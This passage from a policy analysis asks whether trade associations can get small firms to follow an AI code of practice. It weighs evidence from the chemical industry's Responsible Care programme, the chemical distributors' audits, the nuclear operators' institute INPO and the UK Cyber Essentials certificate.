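Associations can help to change professional norms. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, studied accounting firms in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997. The firms mainly did accountancy at first, but by the end several called themselves multidisciplinary practices and also sold management consulting, financial advice and legal services. The provincial and national institutes of chartered accountants endorsed the change and urged members to adopt it. The institutes also gave members a place to debate it, represented the profession's new identity to outsiders, and could monitor whether members met the profession's expectations.

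Before a new practice can spread widely, somebody has to describe a general failing in the field and present the practice as its solution. Greenwood and colleagues call this key step "theorization". One agency's chatbot giving the wrong notice period is just an anecdote, but an association could collect ten such cases, conclude that agents are letting chatbots give unchecked legal advice, and recommend a list of topics that chatbots must pass to staff. No single agency is well placed to do this, and an association doesn't need the power to punish to do it.

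But the Alberta accountants had reason to expect more income from a wider range of services, whereas following an AI code mostly takes up time. They also belonged to a profession whose institutes had much more authority than a typical trade association. The study covered a single case, with no comparison group to show what the firms would have done without the endorsement. It is good evidence that associations can make a change respectable, but much weaker evidence that they can persuade members to accept a burden.

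### Why a badge might help

Club theory explains why a firm might follow a code out of self-interest. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the theory to voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to do more than the law requires. Only participants can use the programme's brand and gain the reputation it brings, and one firm's use of the brand does not use it up for the others. Economists call a benefit with both properties a club good.

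In the worked example, expulsion costs a firm more if customers trust only firms that display the association's badge. An expelled firm then loses the £1,000 a year it would have made by following the code along with everyone else. If a breach has a 50% chance of being detected, the threat of a four-year expulsion is enough to deter a firm that cares about later years as much as the present one, even if it places no value on the association's other services.

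This works only if the badge is credible. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), the same two researchers separate a firm's decision to join from its later decision to comply or shirk, and say the later decision is likely to depend on monitoring and enforcement. Their tools against shirking are outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring lets firms shirk even when the standards are strong. It evaluated the programmes' rules, so it is better evidence of whether firms could shirk than of how many did.

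Strict standards make a badge more informative but discourage firms from joining. They can discourage small firms more, because the same requirement can take up a much larger share of their time. One solution is a badge with several levels, as in the LEED scheme for green buildings. A one-person business could earn the lowest level by not giving its AI agent access to its payment card, while a larger firm would also need to keep an incident log.

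Potoski and Prakash also note that small firms may fail to comply because they lack the skills or information to do so. If a letting agency does not know how to test a chatbot for manipulation, punishing it would achieve little.

Customers may not reward the badge. A tenant who needs a flat is unlikely to choose an agent by its use of AI. Customers may also punish firms that lack a badge without paying extra to those that have one, which would make the badge an ordinary business expense. Club theory therefore fits small firms that sell to large companies or public bodies better than those that sell to the public, such as cafés.

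### When nobody blames the trade

All of this assumes that members share a reputation worth protecting, as chemical companies did. According to King and Lenox, industry polls found that most of the public did not distinguish between individual chemical companies, and the accident that killed thousands at Bhopal, India, in 1984 damaged all their reputations. But when a café's chatbot quotes the wrong price, the customer will probably blame that café, or perhaps AI, rather than cafés in general.

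In the worked example, this means each firm that follows the code adds much less than £30 to every other member's reputation. If it added less than £20, the 100 firms would lose money even if they all followed the code. There would be no shared gain to free-ride on, and an association that served only its members' interests would have no reason to enforce the code. The code could still be worth having for tenants and customers, but they do not pay the association's subscriptions.

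In some trades, one firm's failures are more likely to harm the others. Several leaks of tenants' data in one year, for example, could plausibly make tenants suspicious of letting agents in general and lead the government to regulate how agents use AI. Firms may want to prevent such rules even if their customers haven't noticed a problem. But Lenox suggests that outsiders were probably not much concerned when smaller firms stayed out of the chemical scheme, and one-person businesses that use AI are even smaller than those firms.

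| Theory | Prediction for small firms that use AI | Where compliance is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action (Olson) | Firms join for the services and skip the costly parts of the code | Where a contract or a valuable service depends on following it |
| Institutional theory (DiMaggio and Powell) | Firms copy their peers, starting with what is easiest to see | Close-knit trades whose owners meet often |
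| Professional change (Greenwood and colleagues) | Firms accept a new practice once their association has defined the problem and endorsed a solution | Professions with a strong shared identity |
| Club theory (Potoski and Prakash) | Firms comply if customers value the badge and somebody checks | Firms that sell to large or public customers |
| Three-party model (Abbott and colleagues) | Associations spread rules well but check them badly | Schemes with a separate, independent checker |

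These predictions often overlap, since a close-knit profession may also have demanding customers. They differ for a firm that belongs to an active association and knows that nobody will check its work. Olson's theory implies that the firm will stop reading the chatbot's transcripts once that becomes tedious, while institutional theory allows that it may continue because its owner has come to think that a competent letting agent reads them.

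## Did the chemical industry's codes change what firms did?

Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, relied on peer pressure and shared norms for its first decade, with almost no punishment. Olson's theory predicts that many members would skip the costly parts. Researchers could check this because larger US factories must report their toxic chemical emissions to a public register, whether or not they belong to the programme.

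### A code that firms marked themselves on

Responsible Care grew out of a loss of public trust in the chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox. After the Bhopal disaster, the large companies realised they could do little about this alone. In 1989 their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership.

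Few other industries did anything similar. Nash found in *Industry Codes of Practice* that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the US had codes of environmental management. These codes appeared mostly in industries that the public distrusted and that a few very large companies dominated.

Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They covered emergency response and community relations, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship" (taking some responsibility for how suppliers and customers handle a product). The codes told firms what to do but not what results to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could in principle meet it by using less paper in its offices.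 An AI code that required "a process for reviewing chatbot answers" would have the same weakness, since a firm could satisfy it by glancing at one conversation a month.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Firms could move at their own pace, and the association expelled nobody for falling behind. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At first only a consultant knew how each member was doing, according to Nash, but in 1996 the board began giving the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, which urged them to do more. Some of those firms reportedly resigned from the association.

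How seriously firms took the codes depended on what they already did. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members. Some had merely written down their existing practices or used the programme as publicity, while at others senior managers put substantial money into it. But nearly all had become more active in their local communities and all 16 demanded more of their distributors, which are the parts of the programme that outsiders could most easily see.

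### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of each chemical, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and a simple total of pounds would be misleading. They based the weights on the size of spill that legally requires emergency action. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

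They then estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and what it makes. For each sector and year, they fitted the equation

expected emissions = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²

where size depends on the number of employees, and *a*, *b* and *c* vary by sector and year. A plant's score is its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, in standardised units, so a high score means that it pollutes more than similar plants. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by their size. A firm improves if its score falls from one year to the next.

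From 1990 to 1996, members improved 0.045 units a year less than similar non-members. The gap is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant.

The gap is no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox add firm fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between firms. The estimate becomes −0.070 with a standard error of 0.040, so it could plausibly be zero. This comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore decent evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that membership slowed it down.

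Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their previous rate. Without a comparison group, the association could have cited the overall fall as evidence that its programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing critics' attention to them.

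The firms that joined were also dirtier than average for their sectors, and this selection effect makes the comparison harder to interpret. Their plants may have been difficult to clean up, in which case slow progress is weak evidence about the programme's effect. Or they may have joined for protection. King and Lenox argue that membership works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a firm can show that it followed accepted practice.

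In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the reasons for joining. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, since it has to do some of the work anyway. But that pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure, membership is the likely cause. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

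The draft found no average reduction in pollution, and in some versions of the analysis members' plants emitted 7 to 9% more per employee. The estimate published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, implies that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel almost four years of the sector's average 4% annual decline.

That number warrants some caution because it depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the draft's unadjusted data, members' emissions per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, while non-members' fell by only 2.6%. But neither of two different methods showed that the programme reduced pollution, and the association's lack of outside checks is a plausible explanation.

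### Accidents seem to have fallen

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants.

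The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The larger estimate implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, almost four times the rate of non-members. Members did run more hazardous plants, but probably not that much more hazardous. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers normally use. Even the smaller estimate, 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, would be a substantial benefit if it is real, a fall of roughly 30%.

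Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution because of who pays and who benefits. A company that prevents an explosion saves on insurance and legal claims. Much of the work is getting managers' attention, which a signed annual report and questions from other chief executives can help do. Workers want to avoid accidents too. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals, so a firm could spend a lot and get little back.

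AI errors can resemble either accidents or pollution. A guesthouse loses money if its chatbot promises free cancellation, so a reminder from its association may be enough to make the owner check the settings. But if a letting agency's chatbot wrongly tells tenants that they can't reclaim a deposit, the tenants lose money and the agency may never hear about it. A code is much less likely to fix the tenants' problem if nobody checks whether firms follow it.

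Responsible Care also helped the industry financially. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began. Investors may have been right to worry less, since accidents probably became rarer. But the industry's reputation could recover even though members' emissions fell no faster than other firms', and an association that exists to protect its members' reputation might reasonably regard that as success.

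### Compulsory audits changed little

The association eventually accepted that it needed outside checks. In 2002 Terry Yosie, its vice president for Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle, the newspaper of one critic's university, that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). There was also less reason to keep the old codes, because by then laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

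Independent auditors began certifying members in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007. The auditors visit a firm's headquarters and some of its plants, and the firm must renew its certificate every three years.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article, King credits the industry with responding constructively to his research after initial resistance, and suggests that the changes were having a positive effect. But the research he cites was published in 2005, before compulsory audits could have achieved much.

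Later studies found no clear benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical firms before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but an effect on emissions should have been easier to detect.

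The most likely explanation is that auditors checked firms' management systems rather than their emissions. Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft that certification requires a firm to have a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress, but does not set a level of emissions. A company with a well-documented system can therefore pass even if its plant pollutes heavily. An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor checked whether a letting agency had a policy on chatbots. The auditor would learn more by asking the chatbot about a gas leak.

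The association now publishes members' results, but these do not settle the question either. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition showed a 2% increase, alongside a 14% rise in the number of facilities reporting such pollutants. Neither emissions figure is compared with those of firms outside the association.

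### The distributors who expelled their members

Chemical distributors store, transport and resell what manufacturers make. Like a small firm that uses AI, they handle a risky product that somebody else produced. Their trade association, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, went much further than the manufacturers' association did.

The chemical distributors' association wrote its own code, the Responsible Distribution Process, in 1991 because manufacturers were already inspecting distributors. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled chemicals, and Nash reports that supply contracts let manufacturers audit distributors' sites freely. Each manufacturer had its own checklist, so a distributor with ten suppliers might have to prepare for ten different inspections. The association later tightened its code in stages.

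| Date | What the association required | What happened to members that did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | A self-assessment | It suspended several firms, all of which later complied and rejoined |
| October 1994 | Written environmental policies, posted to an outside company for checking | It ended three firms' memberships in 1995 |
| May 1998 | An audit on site by an outside company | It ended nine firms' memberships |

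Members pushed for the audits because one inspection that every supplier accepted would be less trouble than many. Free-riding is less of a problem with these audits than with a shared reputation, because a distributor that skips the audit may lose a supplier.

By April 2000 the auditors had inspected more than 120 firms and found only three with problems serious enough to need a second audit. Most members may have prepared well, or the audit may have been easy to pass. Some manufacturers evidently doubted that the audit was enough, because it checked only whether distributors had written procedures. A group that included Dow, Shell and ExxonMobil negotiated an extra inspection for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals. Inspectors recorded what a distributor's staff actually did, such as how they unloaded trucks. Eighteen manufacturers paid for these inspections and could read the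 reports before signing or renewing a contract.

Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", in which large companies set rules for the firms they trade with. The chemical manufacturers soon faced it themselves, when Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers in 1999 to get certified under an international environmental standard. Responsible Care then offered voluntary checks by teams that included other chemical industry managers. Ford was sceptical of these checks and wanted an independent auditor.

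It isn't known whether the distributors' code prevented any spills. Nash proposed comparing distributors that supply Responsible Care members' products with those that do not, but had no results from such a comparison. The case shows that a trade association can make its members accept outside audits and can survive expelling those who refuse. But compulsory audits don't automatically improve safety, as the manufacturers' experience with them shows.

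The code did last. One distributor, Acme-Hardesty, passed its three-yearly check in 2019 (Painting & Coating Industry, *Acme-Hardesty Passes Responsible Distribution Verification*, 2019). The association, since renamed the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, now also offers a certificate for individual professionals (*ACD Launches First-Ever Professional Certificate for ACD Responsible Distribution*, 2025). But it is less keen on government-imposed audits. In testimony to a US House committee, Erstad (2024) listed third-party audits among the association's three main concerns about a new federal safety rule. An association may accept outside audits more readily when it picks the auditor and writes the questions.

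### Who joins when nobody gets expelled?

Expelling members may matter most for its effect on which firms apply. Lenox summarises his 2003 study with Nash, which compared four trade association programmes using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members.

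Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out others. The reasoning is that a careless firm gains more from a respectable badge than a careful firm does if nobody checks. An AI badge that any member can display after filling in a checklist might therefore appeal most to firms whose use of AI would worry their customers.

### Nuclear operators had a regulator behind them

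The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electricity companies founded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Every US company with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the outlet that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

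INPO has several ways to put pressure on a poorly run plant. Slides by its former chief executive, Ellis, mention numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. INPO keeps its assessments confidential, which probably makes operators more frank with inspectors. Some inspectors are on loan from other nuclear companies and know what to look for.

But the NRC's power stood behind INPO's advice. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that INPO had no legal authority over its members and that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's reports in place of official inspections. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignores INPO therefore risks being reported to the NRC and possibly having the plant shut down.

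Nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to watch one another. INPO's founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said that each licensed operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Operators were few, and because regulation limited competition between them, they had less reason to hide good ideas or suspect a rival's motives. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to set up a similar body, but noted differences that would make this harder. US reactors stood on 66 sites and belonged to 26 companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

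INPO's own contribution is hard to measure. The US has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC inspected the same plants throughout.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Small firms that use AI lack most of what made the stronger schemes work.

| | Chemical manufacturers | Chemical distributors | Nuclear operators | Small firms that use AI |
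|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | About 180 members | At least 120 members | 26 companies | Often thousands in one trade |
| Who could impose a serious loss | Nobody, in the programme's first decade | Manufacturers, by ending a contract | The NRC, by closing a plant | Usually nobody, but sometimes a large customer |
| What outsiders could see | Emissions | Extra inspection reports, for 18 manufacturers | The NRC's own inspections | Public chatbots, but not staff's use of AI |
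| Measured effect | No faster fall in emissions, probably fewer accidents | None measured | No comparison group | None yet |

The clearest difference is the lack of a regulator. Unlike a nuclear plant, which needs government permission to operate, a café can use a chatbot without anyone's permission. In most trades, an association that discovers dangerous use of AI has no authority it can threaten to call. But some small firms work in licensed professions or regulated sectors, where an association's position is closer to INPO's.

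AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Even in chemicals, the law exempts plants with fewer than ten full-time staff from reporting, and a similar exemption for AI incidents would exclude almost every business in the UK. King and Lenox warn that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" for lack of data.

Measuring a factory's emissions requires equipment and usually the owner's cooperation, but anyone can type a question into a public chatbot. An association could send the same 30 questions to every member's chatbot twice a year and compare the answers with those from non-members. This would test results directly, which the chemical audits failed to do. The association would still need another way to find out whether an employee pastes customers' bank details into a personal AI account, or whether an AI agent has access to the firm's payment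 card.

The distributors' experience applies best to small firms that depend on a few large customers. Suppose a letting agency manages flats for five corporate landlords, and each starts sending it a different questionnaire about AI. The agency would probably welcome a single audit from its trade association that all five accept, and would have a reason to pass it. The landlords would need to insist on seeing how the agency's chatbot behaves, as the chemical manufacturers insisted on seeing how trucks were unloaded. Otherwise, the agency could satisfy them with paperwork.

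Pressure from suppliers will be harder to reproduce in AI. Chemical manufacturers had a limited number of distributors. They could visit the distributors' sites, and a distributor's mistakes could damage the manufacturer's reputation. A frontier developer may have millions of small customers who signed up online, and cannot inspect them one by one. It could restrict what its product does, but that is different from auditing how a firm uses it.

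Without pressure from suppliers or large customers, a café association that made AI audits compulsory would probably lose far more than nine members.

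## How did basic cybersecurity reach small firms?

Small firms rarely have a specialist to look after their computers, just as they rarely have one for AI. The UK government has tried since 2014 to get them to take a few basic security precautions, and it publishes figures on how many do.

### Five controls and a certificate

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations that have five basic protections. A certified firm must use firewalls, set up its devices securely, limit each account to what its user needs, block malicious software and install security updates promptly. These protections target common attacks that take little skill. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that owns the scheme, compares the attackers to a thief who tries a front door to see if it is unlocked.

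For the standard Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, somebody at board level signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. This testing goes further than the chemical industry's audits, which checked management systems instead of emissions. Firms have to renew either certificate every year.

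Five organisations ran the scheme at first. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* brochure explains that a single delivery partner, IASME, replaced them in 2020. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a consultancy carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that IASME had licensed more than 340 companies to assess applicants by early 2024. These companies often advise applicants as well as assess them. Ten of the 33 certified organisations that the evaluators interviewed said their assessor regularly gave them useful guidance.

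Central government also requires the certificate for some contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. This requirement applies to firms whether or not they belong to a trade association.

### How many small firms have it?

The government counts certificates in a quarterly data set, *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024). *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), by the security vendor CyberSmart, divides the certificates issued in the year to June 2026 by the number of private businesses with employees. The table below also shows awareness and average cost. The awareness figure comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses. The average cost comes from an earlier evaluation of how the scheme works, and covers both the fee and the changes a firm had to make.

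| Size of firm | Had heard of the scheme | Certificates issued | Certificates as a share of firms | Plus certificates as a share of firms | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 14% | 16,555 | 1.4% | 0.4% | £1,894 |
| Small (10 to 49 employees) | 25% | 16,237 | 7.4% | 2.2% | £4,741 |
| Medium | 56% | 9,151 | 23.8% | 9.6% | £6,267 |
| Large | 64% | 4,302 | 51.6% | 25.8% | £31,459 |

These shares are probably a little too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates, and some certificates belong to public bodies and charities, which are not in the count of businesses. The count also excludes businesses with no employees. Including them would cut the micro firms' share to about 0.3%.

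The survey found that 12% of small businesses held the certificate, up from 5% a year earlier, while the certificate records show a rise from 6.2% to 7.4%. The figures differ because the survey relies on what people remember, so the records are the better guide. Nearly one in five respondents did not know whether their organisation met any of the three security standards they were asked about, even though each was the person most responsible for cybersecurity there.

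Low awareness explains only part of the low uptake of Cyber Essentials. Just 17% of all businesses and 14% of micro firms had heard of the scheme, but at most about one in ten of the micro firms aware of it has a certificate. The equivalent figure for large firms is about eight in ten.

Cost probably explains some of this difference. A micro firm with five staff would spend £1,894, or about £380 per employee, while a company with 500 staff would spend £31,459, or about £63 per employee. The micro firm's bill is also close to the £2,000 assumed for the AI code in the earlier worked example.

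The scheme is growing, though from a low base. The share of micro firms with a certificate rose by about 23% in the year to June 2026, and at that rate it would reach 10% in about nine years. CyberSmart estimates that 85% to 90% of certificates are renewed each year, although the data do not track individual firms.

### Customers ask for it

Most certified organisations first applied because of their customers. In the DSIT evaluation's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 53% of micro firms gave a contract or a customer's requirement as their main reason. Another 32% mainly wanted to reassure customers, attract new ones or stand out from competitors. Only 9% mainly wanted to improve their own security. One micro employer told the evaluators that the government's approach of "asking nicely" was not working.

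Recent applicants more often give voluntary reasons for certifying. In the year to June 2026, about 29% of certificates followed a requirement from a customer, regulator, insurer or grant provider, while 40% were meant to give customers confidence and 30% to improve security generally. These figures include renewals, and a firm that first certified to win a contract may later renew for other reasons. CyberSmart also points out that a firm may certify to reassure customers who expect certification, even if no contract requires it.

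Commercial contracts accounted for 5,736 certificates over the year, slightly more than the 5,291 from government contracts. Government contracts had been ahead in the summer of 2023. In the Breaches Survey, the share of large businesses that require suppliers to have the certificate rose from 10% to 26% in a year, but the size of that increase is uncertain because only 155 large businesses took part.

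The government is trying to speed this up. Companies that sign its Cyber Resilience Pledge promise to require the certificate from suppliers where the risk justifies it. The government has also announced £90 million for cybersecurity, with a focus on small and medium firms (DSIT, 2026).

Pressure from customers to hold the certificate mostly reaches small firms that sell to large organisations, since only 3% of all businesses require it from their suppliers.

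Certified suppliers sometimes still face the kind of repeated checks that the chemical distributors' common audit was meant to prevent. About three quarters of Cyber Essentials holders say the certificate reduces the effort of proving their security to customers, but some still have to fill in the same long questionnaires. One large company told the evaluators that no questionnaire it received let certified firms skip the remaining questions.

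### Where small firms get advice

Small firms mostly get cybersecurity advice from whoever looks after their computers. In the Breaches Survey, 44% of businesses had looked for outside information or guidance in the past year. An IT or security consultant was named as a source by 27% of businesses, and the NCSC by only 1%. Among micro firms, 24% named a consultant, 4% an online search and 2% their bank.

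Very few businesses named a trade association. DSIT counts trade bodies as a possible source but does not list them among the most common. The last source on that list is online searching, at 4%, so the share for trade associations is probably lower and cannot be much higher.

The 4% figure is far below the 36% of SMEs that told Enterprise Nation they would turn to an industry body for technology advice. Enterprise Nation asked where firms would go, while DSIT asked where they had gone, and its telephone interviewers did not read out a list of answers. People forget sources when nobody prompts them, so 4% may be too low. Still, many firms seem to consider their association a sensible place to ask for advice but get it elsewhere.

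An association can still start the process. A director of Kirbys, a small law firm in Harrogate, had never heard of Cyber Essentials before attending a free webinar by the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors. The director then talked to the firm's outside IT company, which explained the technical language and helped with the preparation. Kirbys got its certificate in 2021. If surveyed, the firm might well have named only the IT company as its source of advice.

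An owner without an IT company may have nobody suitable to ask. Only 3% of the micro firms surveyed had someone in an IT role looking after cybersecurity. One micro firm owner asked their grandchildren for recommendations, but found that they "go too deep".

Government campaigns reach more firms than the certificate does but have a weaker effect. When interviewers named several government schemes and guides, 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of those, 38% (about 22% of all businesses) said they had changed something as a result, and 46% had done nothing. Smaller businesses complained that guidance assumed larger systems than theirs, and asked for simple step-by-step instructions.

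About 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, but only 5% said they held the certificate. The most common controls often come switched on, or an IT company can install them once. 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had firewalls. Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, which takes continuing attention.

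Small firms' attention to cybersecurity can lapse. The share of small businesses that had assessed their cybersecurity risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year. The share with a formal security policy fell by seven percentage points, and the share with a continuity plan that covers cyberattacks fell by nine. All three had risen the year before and are now back at about their 2023/2024 levels, so there is no sign of lasting improvement. Small firms may have made an effort for one year and then stopped, or the earlier sample may have included more careful firms.

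### The survey's question about AI

The 2025/2026 survey was the first in the series to include questions about AI. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Firms often don't follow through on their security plans, so the 38% figure is weak evidence of what those firms will do.

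The 24% may slightly understate the share of firms already using AI that have such practices, because firms that are only considering AI have less need of them. But the question covered only cybersecurity, and a firm that protects its data well against theft could still let its chatbot quote the wrong price.

Some small firms had set sensible limits on their use of AI without an AI code of practice. One said its only AI system, a website chatbot, was "very restricted" and that using it was "like talking to our website". The owner of another would want to see the equivalent of an accountancy qualification before letting an AI product handle the firm's spreadsheets. That owner would presumably value a badge for AI products more than one for the firms that use them.

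Cyber Essentials now covers some of the risks of using AI. According to *Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, the assessment includes any online service that stores or processes company data. That should include an AI assistant into which staff paste customers' emails. The scheme can require the firm to control who logs in to the assistant, but it does not check whether the assistant's answers are right.

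### Do certified firms really make 92% fewer claims?

The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from insurance claims. In her 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. She presented this as proof that the scheme improves security, but did not say how many claims the figure was based on.

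The NCSC says the 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The impact evaluation gives more detail about an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims in 2022. That figure came from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy, and the 92% figure probably comes from a similar comparison.

The two groups differ even though they have the same policy. Certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can opt in to £25,000 of cover at no extra cost, while uncertified ones presumably had to buy theirs. A firm that pays for cyber insurance may be more worried about an attack, and is more likely to remember the policy when one happens. In the Breaches Survey, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had any cyber insurance. Some certified firms also have a larger policy elsewhere and might claim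 on that instead. These differences would reduce claims on the free policy even if certification prevented no attacks.

Certified firms may also have been more careful to begin with. The evaluators asked certificate holders how likely they would have been to introduce each of the five controls without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The evaluators acknowledge that people tend to overestimate how well they would have behaved. But if the answers are even roughly right, much of the difference in claims existed before certification.

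Suppose 100 in every 10,000 uncertified organisations make a claim, compared with 8 in every 10,000 certified ones. The scheme's own effect depends on how many claims the certified organisations would have made without it.

| Claims per 10,000 certified organisations without the scheme | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|
| 100 (no selection effect) | 92% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 25 | 68% |
| 10 | 20% |
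| 8 | None |

Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some claims, because otherwise certified organisations would already have had to be 12.5 times less likely to claim, which is hard to believe. But a twofold or fourfold difference is quite plausible, given how differently the two groups came to be insured. Certified firms may also be more attractive targets, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. On balance, 92% is probably too high, but the published figures don't show by how much.

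Technical tests provide good evidence that the five controls make a firm harder to attack. A 2019 study by Such and colleagues, cited in the evaluation, found 137 vulnerabilities in 20 small and medium firms. The controls fully dealt with 69% of them and partly dealt with another 29%. These results don't show how many certified firms keep the controls working all year. The controls also offer less protection against phishing, in which an attacker tricks staff with a fraudulent message. In the Breaches Survey, 38% of businesses had experienced phishing.

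The evaluation cannot show whether the controls worked, because it measured confidence instead of attacks. About 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them. But 96% of certificate holders said they took cybersecurity seriously, and so did 94% of organisations that had never been certified. The evaluators reached certificate holders mainly through the companies that had assessed them, and did not match the two groups in detail.

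Clark also said that organisations have fewer supplier-related incidents if they require their suppliers to get certified. The evaluation published the same day offers little support for this claim. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to tell.

Counting reported incidents would not be a simple solution. An earlier survey found that 50% of certified organisations had noticed at least one attempted attack in the past year, compared with 24% of those that had never been certified. This is probably because certified organisations are better at noticing attacks, or were already more exposed to them before they were certified.

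The insurer could run a fairer test by comparing claims from firms that applied only because a contract required it with claims from similar uncertified firms. Applicants already state why they want the certificate, so the insurer could identify these firms. Firms that had no choice are less likely to have been unusually careful beforehand. The government cannot easily run this test itself. Kanishka Narayan (2025), a minister at DSIT, repeated the 92% figure in a parliamentary answer, but said the government did not hold data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident.

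### Card payments: a rule in every contract

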